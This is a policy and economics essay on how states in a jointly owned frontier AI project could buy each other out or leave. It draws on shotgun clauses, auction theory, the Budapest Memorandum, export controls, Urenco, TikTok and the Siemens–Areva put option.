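In an ordinary sealed-bid auction with two bidders, each is willing to bid its valuation plus the loss it would suffer if the other won. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove in *Strategic nonparticipation* (1996) that the bidder with the larger sum wins. With the numbers above, Y would win for about 220, although X values the object more.

With three bidders, the same fears can lead to different results. Suppose that P, Q and R each value an object at 100. P and Q would each lose 80 if the other got it but only 20 if R got it, and R would lose 50 if either P or Q got it. If P and Q each bid to stop the other from winning, they bid up to about 180, and both end up about 80 worse off, whichever of them wins. If they both stop at 120, R wins for slightly more, and all three end up only about 20 worse off. The auction's rules do not determine which of these happens, so nine founders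 bidding separately for an AI project could not predict the result from their valuations and fears alone.

A state might even do best not to bid. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that one bidder's presence can frighten a second into paying too much, and that if the first withdraws, a third that it fears less than the second may win. They describe a struggle over the mineral water company Perrier, in which the French food group BSN proposed giving control to Nestlé, a powerful competitor, because BSN's chairman feared the Italian Agnelli group more. Smaller members of an AI project might likewise help pay for a buyout by the member they feared least.

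### States outside the deal

A shotgun price depends only on what the model is worth to the two owners and on what they fear from each other. Suppose B's loss is 100, so a buyout by A raises the owners' total from 400 to 500. If a third state, C, would lose 200, the total for all three falls from 400 to 300, and the buyout does more harm than good. C has no share and no vote, and its loss does not affect the price.

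C could offer to pay the owners not to trigger the clause, but each would gain by triggering it. A would gain 149 by naming 251, and B would gain 74 by naming 374. Stopping both would cost C at least 223, more than the 200 it would lose. Even if C had more to lose and did pay, the owners could ask for another payment the next year. If ten outside states would lose 20 each, each would also have a reason to wait for the others to pay. The seller in Jehiel and colleagues' model avoids this problem by threatening each buyer separately and keeping its word, which a government would find much harder.

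MacAskill's design gives countries in good standing a small stake. They split 5% of the equity equally, and those with large populations receive more on top of that. If there were 180 such countries and the project were worth $1 trillion, each equal share would be worth about $280 million. If the United States bought these shares at full value, a small country would receive roughly that sum, but it would then depend on the United States alone for the benefits the treaty had promised, including cheap but restricted access to the project's models.

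### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

Jehiel and colleagues took their title from a real case. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, with about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers (Cruise 2026, *The Budapest Memorandum*). Jehiel and colleagues cite an estimate that a working arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had little use for the ageing weapons, but both worried that another country, perhaps in the Middle East, would get them.

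Snopes' *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* (2022) explains that Ukraine had three demands. Russia agreed to compensate it for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States agreed to pay for eliminating the missiles and their sites. Jehiel and colleagues list the American payments: a first $175 million, then $350 million in economic aid and $350 million for dismantling in 1994, and a further $200 million from President Clinton. They assume that Russia cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine had asked for $3 billion in all. Jehiel and colleagues saw this as an example of their result, since two states that did not want the weapons paid to stop anyone else from getting them.

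The third demand was for security. On 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Budapest Memorandum with Ukraine. They promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, not to use force or economic coercion, and to consult one another (Encyclopedia of Ukraine, *Budapest Memorandum*). Ukraine finished transferring the arsenal to Russia in June 1996, according to LB.ua's *Юрій Костенко* (2026), an interview with Yuriy Kostenko, a former minister for nuclear safety.

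After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine called for consultations under the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994), and Russia refused to attend. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, 20 years after the signing. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and the war has lasted almost five years. *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026) reports that the same parties are preparing for another attempt at a settlement. On the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026, Clinton wrote that Ukraine had kept its side of the agreement and had every right to expect the same of the other signatories (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine kept its word*, 2026).

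Kostenko believes the war would not have begun if Ukraine had kept the weapons, but Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who helped negotiate the memorandum, told Averre that keeping them was never realistic. Most of the infrastructure for maintaining them was in Russia, building a replacement would have been very expensive, and Western countries would probably have avoided close ties with a nuclear-armed Ukraine. If Pifer is right, Ukraine sold something it could not have used for long, and the payments may have been a reasonable price.

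The case still reveals a gap in the 1996 model. Jehiel and colleagues note that a seller could also suffer from a sale, but they leave this aside to concentrate on the buyers. Their conclusion that Ukraine had been "amply rewarded" was fair as far as the money went. But the deal also included Russian security promises that had to hold for decades after Ukraine gave up the weapons, and Russia broke them. A state that sold its share of a frontier model could be in more danger than Ukraine was, because a working model could add a lot to the buyer's strength, while the old warheads added little to Russia's.

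### Deleting the model

If everyone fears a sole owner, the owners could destroy the model. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu 2006) extends the theory to include harm to the seller and lets the seller destroy the object. Destroying it is different from not selling it, because other states may also suffer while the seller keeps it. A later version, *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design* (Lu 2007), gives the example that paying North Korea not to sell its nuclear weapons would still leave its neighbours under threat. The seller can then earn more by promising to destroy the weapons and charging each of the others for it.

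The members of an AI project could add deletion to a shotgun clause as a third choice. In the illustration, deletion would leave both A and B with nothing. If B would lose 300 from A's control, it would still sell for 351, because it would end up with 51. If B would lose 500, it would rather delete the model than buy A out for 449. A would then have to lower its price to 399, and B would buy and end up with 1 instead of −49. In general, deletion helps a chooser with a half share only if it would lose more from the other side's control than its own control would be worth to it.

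This protection is also dangerous, because B might threaten to delete the model to get a better price, and a misjudged threat could destroy an asset worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Deletion would leave the data centres and the engineers in place, so the stronger state could start again. The members would also need proof that nobody had kept a copy. If the members could solve these problems, continued sharing would usually be better than deletion, since A and B each get 200 from a deadlocked model.

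### Promises from a stronger buyer

A has a good reason to reassure B. Suppose A promises B secure access to the model, which would reduce B's loss from 300 to 100 at no cost to A. If B believes the promise, it will sell for 251 instead of 351, leaving A with 349 instead of 249 and B with 151 instead of 51. But if A breaks the promise after the sale, B ends up with −49. Unless something will make A keep its word, a sensible B will therefore ask for 351, and both states will end up 100 worse off than if B had sold for 251 and A had kept its promise.

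Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon's (1996) *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* models it with two states that divide some land, then divide it again in each later period. The more land a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war, so a state that gives up land today will be in a weaker position when the next demand comes.

Fearon found that this need not lead to war. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger state takes a little at a time, and the weaker one prefers each small loss to fighting. But war can break out if a concession changes the odds sharply, as when it includes a mountain pass, or if the states cannot divide the land finely enough. Both would be better off if the state that gained the pass could bind itself to demand nothing more. Since it cannot, the other may fight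 to keep the pass.

A buyout of a frontier model would transfer control all at once, so it is more like ceding the mountain pass than a strip of ordinary land. Selling in stages might avoid this sudden transfer but would not necessarily protect the seller. Fearon shows that when small gains greatly change the odds of winning a war, the weaker state can lose almost everything through a series of peaceful concessions. When small gains change those odds only a little, the two states tend to settle near an even balance. Nobody yet knows which case better describes AI.

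In Fearon's model, even a small jump in power can cause a war if the states care enough about the future. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss. If war instead destroys a fraction d of everything at stake, a state prefers to fight now only if waiting would reduce its chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth, the state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no jump in power is large enough to make the state prefer fighting now.

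War between the members of a joint AI project therefore seems unlikely, because it would destroy a great deal. By the same reasoning, less destructive forms of resistance seem more likely. MacAskill suggests that some countries might threaten cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, if the United States developed AGI alone. An American buyout would put the United States in that position. Members that expected to be powerless afterwards would have the most reason to resist between the notice and the handover.

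Two states that both want an indivisible object, such as a model, could draw lots for it, with the same odds that each would have in a war. Both would do better on average because they would avoid the damage of fighting, so Powell rejects indivisibility as an explanation for war. He compares drawing lots to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than going to court but useless if the loser can ignore the decision. A shotgun clause is another way to decide who gets the object without the damage of fighting, and it has the same weakness.

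The stronger state could make its promises more believable by giving up some of its power in advance. A could let B keep a shutdown switch or enough compute to run a model of its own. Either would reduce B's loss, but also what A was buying. If A kept sole control, its promises would depend on its goodwill. MacAskill's design includes a promise of this kind, similar to Russia's 1994 promise to Ukraine, not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Members could hold one another to that promise while they shared the project, but after a buyout only the buyer would judge whether it had complied.

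### If AI is an ordinary technology

All of this depends on the seller having a lot to lose. MacAskill writes that American leaders might expect AI to be about as important as electricity, flight or the internet, or they might take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so fast that, for example, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. He thinks they are more likely to hold something close to the first view.

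If the first view is correct, a state that sells its share gives up profits and some influence, but it can buy similar services elsewhere and develop its own models later. Its loss from the other side's control might be 30 instead of 300. A would then name 216, the total would rise from 400 to 570, and B would end up with 186, only 15 less than if it had no such loss. The loss would probably not be zero, because companies also suffer when a competitor acquires something valuable. Jehiel and colleagues apply their model to patents and mergers as well as to weapons. A loss of 30 would not be a strong reason to reject a buy-sell clause, and the main obstacles would be unequal information, unequal wealth and the difficulty of handing over the model.

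The price depends on what the seller believes when it sells, and that belief could be wrong. If B expected to lose 30, it would accept 216. If it then lost 300, it would end up with −84, instead of the 51 it would have had if it had understood the danger. The state hosting the laboratory would probably be the first to learn that a model was more powerful than expected, and would have a reason to make its offer before the others found out. The members are also most likely to deadlock over major decisions such as whether to deploy a model, and they may disagree about those decisions because they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

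## Which states would be allowed to buy

A shotgun clause produces a fair price only if the chooser is free to buy as well as to sell. A state that wanted to take over a frontier model would probably need permission from one or more governments, possibly including the other owner. A proposer that expects the other owner to be refused permission can name a price close to zero and still get the model. Reviews also tend to last longer than the clause's notice period. Governments can impose restrictions quickly, as the United States did within hours on two AI models in June 2026. The owners could approve a list of buyers in advance, which would help as long as they stayed on good terms.

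### What a likely refusal does to the price

In an example with invented numbers, two states each own half of a model, and each values sole control at 500. The proposer already has clearance to buy. The chooser must apply for clearance and will get it with probability q. If it doesn't get clearance, the chooser must sell its half at the price p the proposer named.

At any price p below 250, the chooser wants to buy. If it gets clearance, which happens with probability q, the proposer receives p. Otherwise, the proposer buys the chooser's half and nets 500 − p. The proposer's average payoff is therefore qp + (1 − q)(500 − p).

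Lowering the price by 1 costs the proposer 1 if the chooser gets clearance and earns it 1 if the chooser does not. The proposer therefore does best to name 250 when q, the probability of clearance, is above one half, and almost nothing when q is below one half. If the chooser has no chance of clearance, the clause becomes a call option for the proposer at a price it alone sets.

The contract could instead cancel the notice if a government refuses clearance, leaving both owners in deadlock. If a deadlocked half is worth 200, as in Landeo and Spier's example, a chooser that tries to buy at price p gets 500 − p with probability q and 200 otherwise. The proposer names the lowest price at which the chooser would rather sell, which is (200 + 300q)/(1 + q).

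| Chooser's chance of clearance | Price if refusal forces a sale | Chooser's average | Price if refusal cancels the notice (the chooser sells and receives it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 75% | 250 | 250 | 243 |
| 50% | Any price up to 250 | 250 | 233 |
| 25% | Almost 0 | 125 | 220 |
| 0% | Almost 0 | 0 | 200 |

Cancelling the notice protects a chooser that is unlikely to get clearance, but it gives the screening state a veto. Suppose the state that hosts the laboratory decides on its partner's application and would never approve it. The only alternative to the partner selling is then deadlock. If the host names the price, it can offer 201, and if the partner names it, it can ask for 299. The price can therefore fall anywhere between 200 and 300, as it could if the owners bargained without a clause. A host that preferred deadlock could also block any purchase by its partner.

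Forcing a sale would be worse if the host decided whether its partner was cleared to buy. The host could name a price near zero and then reject its partner's application. Fleischer and Schneider warn of this abuse when public law keeps one owner from buying.

A purchase may also need approval from several governments. If eight governments each had a 90% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. That is low enough that the proposer would name a price close to zero.

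### Investment screening

Many governments review foreign takeovers for threats to national security. Legislators wrote the laws for these reviews mainly for companies, but a state that took control of a laboratory and data centres in another country would probably need approval there too, unless the members of the joint project exempted one another by treaty.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business, and the president can block them. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from its reviews of minority investments, but not of takeovers. All four countries are founding members in MacAskill's design, so even close American allies would need clearance to take over the American part of the project.

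The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in some sensitive fields, including AI. A purchase made without the required approval has no legal effect. The act covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. In the European Union, each member state decides for itself whether to allow a foreign investment, although the European Commission and the other members can comment. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on new rules requiring every member state to screen foreign investment in sensitive technologies such as AI.

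These reviews have legal time limits, as do decisions on export licences, but officials can often stop the clock while they wait for information.

| Procedure | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Typical shotgun notice | 30 to 60 days |
| American investment review | 45 days, then 45 for an investigation and up to 30 more in exceptional cases |
| British investment review | 30 working days, then up to 75 more |
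| German investment review | 2 months to open a full review, then 4 months to decide |
| American export licence | 90 days, unless the dispute goes to the president |
| Chinese licence for restricted technology | 30 working days for a first decision, then 15 for the licence |

A simple case might pass the first stage of review in Washington or London within 60 days, but the purchase of a frontier model would be more complicated. If the contract treated a late closing as a default, a chooser still waiting for approval could lose both its deposit and its chance to buy. Requiring an early decision but allowing a late closing would give poorer states time to pay, and could also leave time for the reviews. But the proposer would have to hold its price until the slowest government finished its review.

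### American controls on chips

A buyer cleared to own a data centre may still face restrictions on who can use its chips. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule on such use. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries.

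*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an American rule in effect since 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one, and the threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Each of the planned European "gigafactories" would have more than 100 times as many chips. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must also identify their end users.

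None of the nine founders in MacAskill's design is on the embargo list, so this part of the rule would not stop one founder from buying out another. It would matter more if the project admitted new members. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. If any of those five governments bought equity in MacAskill's project, it could need an American licence to install the chips it had a right to buy.

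The control on remote access also covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the chips' holder had no part in the original export. A data centre could therefore operate lawfully under one owner and need a licence under the next, even if no chips moved. Data centres already serving the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

The United States has both relaxed and tightened its export controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for sending Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China, so that officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. In May, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies outside China, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.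 The November rule then tightened the controls. An owner that joined a project in January could not have known from the rules in force then whether it would be allowed to buy in December.

### The order against Anthropic

The November rule also abolished a separate control category for model weights, which President Biden's administration had created in January 2025 and President Trump's had declined to enforce. The government may still be able to stop weights from leaving the United States, since it showed in June 2026 that it could restrict a model without such a category.

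Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the US government had helped test the model and had approved its release. Three days after the release, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to suspend exports of Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

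The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to switch off both models for all its customers to comply. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other models could also find. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes.

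S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so.

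Export control experts told Reuters that the department might have lacked the authority, because customers use AI models remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. That argument would not help a state buying a shared model much, because the state would want a copy of the weights on its own computers, and sending the weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export.

The order applied to allies and rivals alike, so it would have stopped a British or Dutch buyer as well as a Chinese one. It would also have kept foreign engineers in an American laboratory from working on the models. It lasted 18 days, more than half of a 30-day notice period. The government seems to have acted out of concern about cyberattacks, not to gain an advantage in a sale. But a host that wanted to obstruct a buyout could issue a similar order on the day its partner chose to buy.

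The joint project that Abecassis and colleagues propose would reduce this danger by leaving out the United States and China. They also advise its members to minimise their use of computing power located in other countries or owned by foreign companies. This would limit the influence of outside governments, but each member could still refuse clearance for the data centres on its own territory.

### China's draft controls

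China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, AI agents and computing clusters. It would ban the export of some and require licences for others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the banned group includes the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data. A Chinese researcher told the newspaper that "core" large models fall under the ban and "important" ones need licences. A model that China owned jointly with another state could well belong to one of these groups.

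Foreigners could still use the restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. The commerce ministry told Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, that it would give near-automatic approval to some exports, including those for joint research that uses resources abroad. China might therefore make it fairly easy to start a joint project but still control whether a foreign partner could take the model away.

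A buyout could come under China's export controls even if the model stayed in China. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer the listed technologies abroad. The commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) applies this requirement to sales of intellectual property and to licences for use abroad. It also applies the requirement when the owner or actual controller of a technology in China becomes a foreign entity, as would happen if a foreign state bought out its Chinese partner.

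Registration can be quick. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state media said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered. This is weak evidence of how long a foreign government would wait for a licence, because registration only requires the exporter to supply information.

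### Urenco's owners try to sell

Most of the owners of the uranium enrichment company Urenco wanted to sell, and several possible buyers were interested, but no sale followed. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or weapons. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the remaining third. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the technology and considers changes of ownership, so Germany has a say through the treaty even though its government holds no shares.

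The governments have allowed a partial sale before. In 2003, the French nuclear company Areva agreed to buy half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business. France then had to sign a new treaty with the three governments on controlling the technology, which it did at Cardiff in 2005. The sale closed in July 2006. It took more than two years, although France was an ally that already had nuclear weapons and its own enrichment industry.

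In 2013 the owners considered a much larger sale. The British government announced in April that it planned to sell its one-third stake. E.ON and RWE also wanted to sell, since Germany had decided two years earlier to give up nuclear power. The Dutch government was more hesitant but began preparing to sell too. Press reports valued the whole company at up to €10 billion and named Areva, the Canadian uranium producer Cameco and the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba among the possible bidders. The governments would have had to agree on safeguards that bound any new owner, and on who could buy the shares if that owner later resold them.

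At the end of 2024, the same four owners still held the same shares in Urenco. Besides clearance, another obstacle was probably the fall in demand for enriched uranium after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which made the company harder to price. Waiting did the owners limited harm because Urenco kept operating and paying dividends, whereas a frontier model would have become obsolete.

### TikTok and the Chinese algorithm

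An American law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the video app's American business, but China controlled the export of the most valuable part, the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. The American government feared that China could use the app to collect data or influence its users. When President Trump first tried to force a sale in August 2020, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its export control list within weeks, so ByteDance would have needed a licence to sell the algorithm. That attempt failed after American courts blocked the president's orders.

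In April 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but Trump returned to office the day after it and repeatedly delayed enforcement. A deal was close in April 2025, but after Trump announced new tariffs, China withheld its approval as part of a trade dispute unrelated to the app.

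The two governments reached an outline agreement in September 2025, and the sale closed on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi-backed investment firm MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and other investors hold the rest. ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the venture, which is retraining it on American users' data. Some members of Congress doubted that the licence complied with the law, which also banned cooperation with ByteDance over the algorithm.

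The sale came 21 months after the law, and the new owners did not get full ownership of what made the business valuable. A licence may be enough for a video app, but with a frontier model it would leave the seller with the right to use the model, which a buyer seeking sole control is paying to prevent. China's October 2026 announcement also applies to licences for use abroad, so a seller could not avoid the Chinese government by licensing a listed technology instead of selling it.

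### When neither owner can buy

Two owners could each block the other from buying. The United States might refuse to let its partner control a laboratory in California, and the partner might refuse to let the United States take over data centres on the partner's territory. If the treaty required them to end the deadlock, they would have to divide the assets, close the project or sell it to an outsider. A tribunal might order a sale, as a Delaware court did when Haley and Talcott could not agree about their restaurant's property.

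Other governments, state-backed investors such as MGX, and large AI companies might bid. The company that had built the models could recognise a bargain that other bidders missed. Selling the whole project to a company would overturn the rule in MacAskill's design that companies have no vote. Every new bidder would also need clearance, possibly from both owners.

Before paying hundreds of billions of dollars for the model, serious bidders would ask for test results, training methods, running costs and known security weaknesses. The losing bidders would keep what they had learned, and some of them might be building rival models. Urenco had an extreme case of access without ownership in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, took designs that Pakistan later used in its nuclear weapons programme.

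More bidders usually mean a higher price, but each additional bidder raises it by less than the one before. In one example, each bidder's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 600, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder that inspects the model also learns from it, which does the sellers 50 worth of harm.

| Number of bidders | Average price | Harm from what bidders learn | Sellers' net gain |
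|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 360 | 200 | 160 |
| 5 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 6 | 429 | 300 | 129 |

The sellers do best with four bidders in this example, and with fewer if each inspection does more harm. States outside the sale might prefer no bidders, because they would bear some of the harm and receive none of the money. A neutral evaluator could test the model for the bidders and give them only the scores. This would reveal less about the model, but bidders would probably lower their offers because they had less information.

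### Approving buyers in advance

The members could avoid much of this by attaching a list of approved buyers to the founding treaty. Each member would agree in advance that the others, alone or as a group, could take over the assets on its territory. Governments could do the slow security reviews before any dispute arose, and a chooser on the list would be a credible buyer from the first day of the notice. The list could also include a few outside states, which would remove the need for open bidding.

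Approved outsiders could protect an owner that lost its clearance to buy. Suppose such an owner is the chooser and may pass its right to buy to an approved state that would pay up to 400 for sole control. If that state pays the full 400, the chooser gets 400 − p by passing on the right and p by selling its own half. The proposer therefore has to name about 200. That is less than the 250 it would name to an unrestricted chooser, but far more than the near-zero price it could name to one with no way to buy.

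Alliances can change while the treaty's list of approved buyers stays the same. Iran was a welcome partner in Eurodif in the mid-1970s and a hostile state by the end of the decade. Approval can also lapse much sooner, as it apparently did for Fable 5 within three days of its release. If members could change the list at any time, it would offer little protection, because a host could remove its partner just before naming a price. But if nobody could change it, a state might be required to hand a powerful model to an enemy, and it would probably refuse.

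One compromise would let members remove a buyer only after a long warning, such as a year, and never after an owner had given notice under the clause. This would probably work for friendly states that disagreed about costs or management, but it would be less reliable in a serious security dispute, when a host would be most tempted to ignore the treaty. The treaty could at least make removal expensive by requiring a state that removed a partner to offer to buy that partner's share at a price agreed when they joined.

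## Put options, call options and other exits that could be kept

A put option, the right to be bought out at an agreed price, is the form of buyout most likely to work in a joint AI project. It lets a state leave without having to buy the model, run it or get permission to take it over. Siemens left a nuclear joint venture this way, and the satellite organisation Intelsat had a standing rule for paying members that withdrew. The members would still need a price formula that neither side could easily exploit. Such exits would suit small members much better than the United States, because the other members could not afford to buy its share.

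### Leaving without taking over

Unlike a shotgun clause, an option settles in advance who will buy and how to work out the price. Suppose a state holds 5% of MacAskill's project, and the project is worth $1 trillion. Under a shotgun clause covering all the owners, the state would need $950 billion to buy instead of selling. With a put option at full value, it would need no money, and the other members would owe it $50 billion for its stake. If they paid in proportion to their holdings, the American part would be about $27 billion.

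A put option also protects a state that fears what its partner would do alone. In the earlier example of states A and B, A could trigger a shotgun clause and leave B with 51 instead of the 200 it had in deadlock. If the only option were a put held by B, A could not force a sale, and B would sell only if the price made up for its loss.

Without an exit clause, a member might have no right to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it, the nature of the treaty implies such a right, or all the parties consent. MacAskill's draft has no article on withdrawal, so an unhappy founder might need every other member's permission to leave. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that takes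 away too much of their sovereignty.

A put option can end a deadlock, though less directly than a shotgun clause. Suppose the United States and four other founders want to deploy a model and the remaining four oppose it. The main version of MacAskill's design requires six of the nine to agree. If one opponent leaves, the decision still needs six of the remaining eight, so the deadlock continues. If a second leaves, five of seven are enough, provided the five also have two-thirds of the votes. The project then continues with seven founders instead of one owner.

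Each departure would make the United States stronger, however. If the remaining members bought a departing state's 5% share in proportion to their holdings, the American share would rise from 52% to 54.7%. The other members who stayed would have less protection, and some might leave because others had. Offering the departing state's shares to the smaller members first would slow this, if they could afford them.

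The United States could not sensibly have the same right, because the others would owe it $520 billion if it used a put option at full value. A treaty would have to limit the option to smaller shares and provide another procedure, such as winding up the project, in case the host left.

### Choosing the formula

The members could base the price on the money a state had invested, on an appraisal, or on the project's later revenue. For example, a state might have paid $5 billion for a 5% share that will be worth $50 billion if the project succeeds and $2 billion if it disappoints.

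| Formula | Price after success | Price after disappointment | How a member could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $5 billion | $5 billion | Leave after a failure, or force others out after a success |
| Appraised value | $50 billion | $2 billion | Withhold information from the appraiser |
| 5% of revenue for ten years | $50 billion, if revenue is $100 billion a year | $2 billion, if revenue is $4 billion a year | Give the model away, or sell it through another body |

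The amount invested is the easiest option price to check, but it gives the option holder a reason to wait until the stake's value has moved in their favor. A state that had invested $5 billion and held a put option would leave after a disappointment, receiving $5 billion for a stake worth $2 billion. If the other members held a call option, they would use it after a success and pay $5 billion for a stake worth $50 billion.

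A put option at cost could also cause something like a bank run. If the members other than the United States had invested $48 billion for their 48%, and the project turned out to be worth only $40 billion, their shares would be worth $19.2 billion. Each would want to collect its money before the others did. An annual cap on payouts would protect the project but make the right to leave less reliable.

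An appraisal follows the value more closely, if the appraiser can determine it. That is hard even for ordinary private companies. Landeo and Spier note that the value of these companies often depends on the founders' skills, business relationships and unwritten knowledge, which the accounts may not show. They mention the break-up of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose accounting side believed that the departing consultants owed it $14.5 billion. In 2000 an arbitrator awarded the accounting side $1 billion. The host of a joint AI project would know more than the appraiser, for the same reasons that it would know more than its partners.

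The treaty would also have to define what the appraiser was valuing. Buyers often pay less for a small share that carries no control, so an appraiser might value a 5% share at less than 5% of the project. If 5% of the project were worth $50 billion, a 30% discount would reduce the value of the share to $35 billion. Members should settle this before they join, when they do not yet know which of them will leave.

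Paying the departing state a share of revenue avoids the need to value the model and gives that state a reason to want the project to do well. But the members that stay would control the revenue. If their own governments accounted for half of the model's use and paid nothing for it, a payment of $5 billion a year would fall to $2.5 billion. They could also replace the model with a successor and stop paying. The formula would have to put a price on government use and include later models. Even then, the departing state would have to trust its former partners to pay for ten years.

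Combining two of these formulas would stop either side from profiting by timing an exit well. A state that chose to leave would receive the lower of its money invested and the appraised value. Members that forced a state out would pay it the higher of the two. In the example, a state that chose to leave would get $5 billion after a success and $2 billion after a disappointment, while a state forced out would get $50 billion and $5 billion respectively. But a state that chose to leave a successful project would give up $45 billion, even if it left because the success frightened it.

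### Siemens and Areva NP

In 2001 the German company Siemens and Areva, a nuclear company controlled by the French state, combined their reactor businesses in a joint venture called Areva NP. Areva held 66% and Siemens 34%. Their agreement gave Siemens a put option, which it used on 27 January 2009. Siemens said that being a minority shareholder considerably limited its freedom to act. According to GPS Daily's *Siemens says received EUR1.62bn for Areva NP stake*, the French government had earlier refused to let Siemens buy a direct stake in Areva.

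The sale did not disturb the business. AREVA (2009) announced that the procedure would not affect the venture's staff, management or technology. Areva already ran the company, so it did not have to take over a plant that Siemens controlled. The know-how and people Siemens had contributed also stayed with the venture (Fieldfisher, *Post-term non-compete and confidentiality clauses*).

The price took more than two years to settle. The companies jointly appointed an expert, who put the share's fair market value at €1.62 billion as of the first quarter of 2009, according to AREVA (2011). Areva paid this in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, which began on 11 March, had damaged the whole nuclear industry's prospects. Because the agreement tied the price to the time of the notice, Areva bore the resulting loss in the share's value. A similar rule in an AI project would stop a host from waiting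 for a departing state's share to lose value. But after a two-year delay, the remaining members would pay the old price for a model they might no longer use.

Siemens did not keep the whole sum. In March 2009, while still a shareholder, it announced an agreement to form a nuclear joint venture with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. Areva said in its *Siemens release* (2009) that this breached a clause forbidding Siemens to compete with Areva NP. Areva began arbitration in April, and the tribunal could raise or lower the price by up to 40%.

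In May 2011 the tribunal found Siemens at fault and ordered it to pay €648 million plus interest. This was the full contractual penalty, 40% of the share's value (AREVA, 2011), and it left Siemens with €972 million before interest. The law firm Bär & Karrer (2013) reports that the tribunal accepted Areva's argument that the talks with Rosatom broke the clause.

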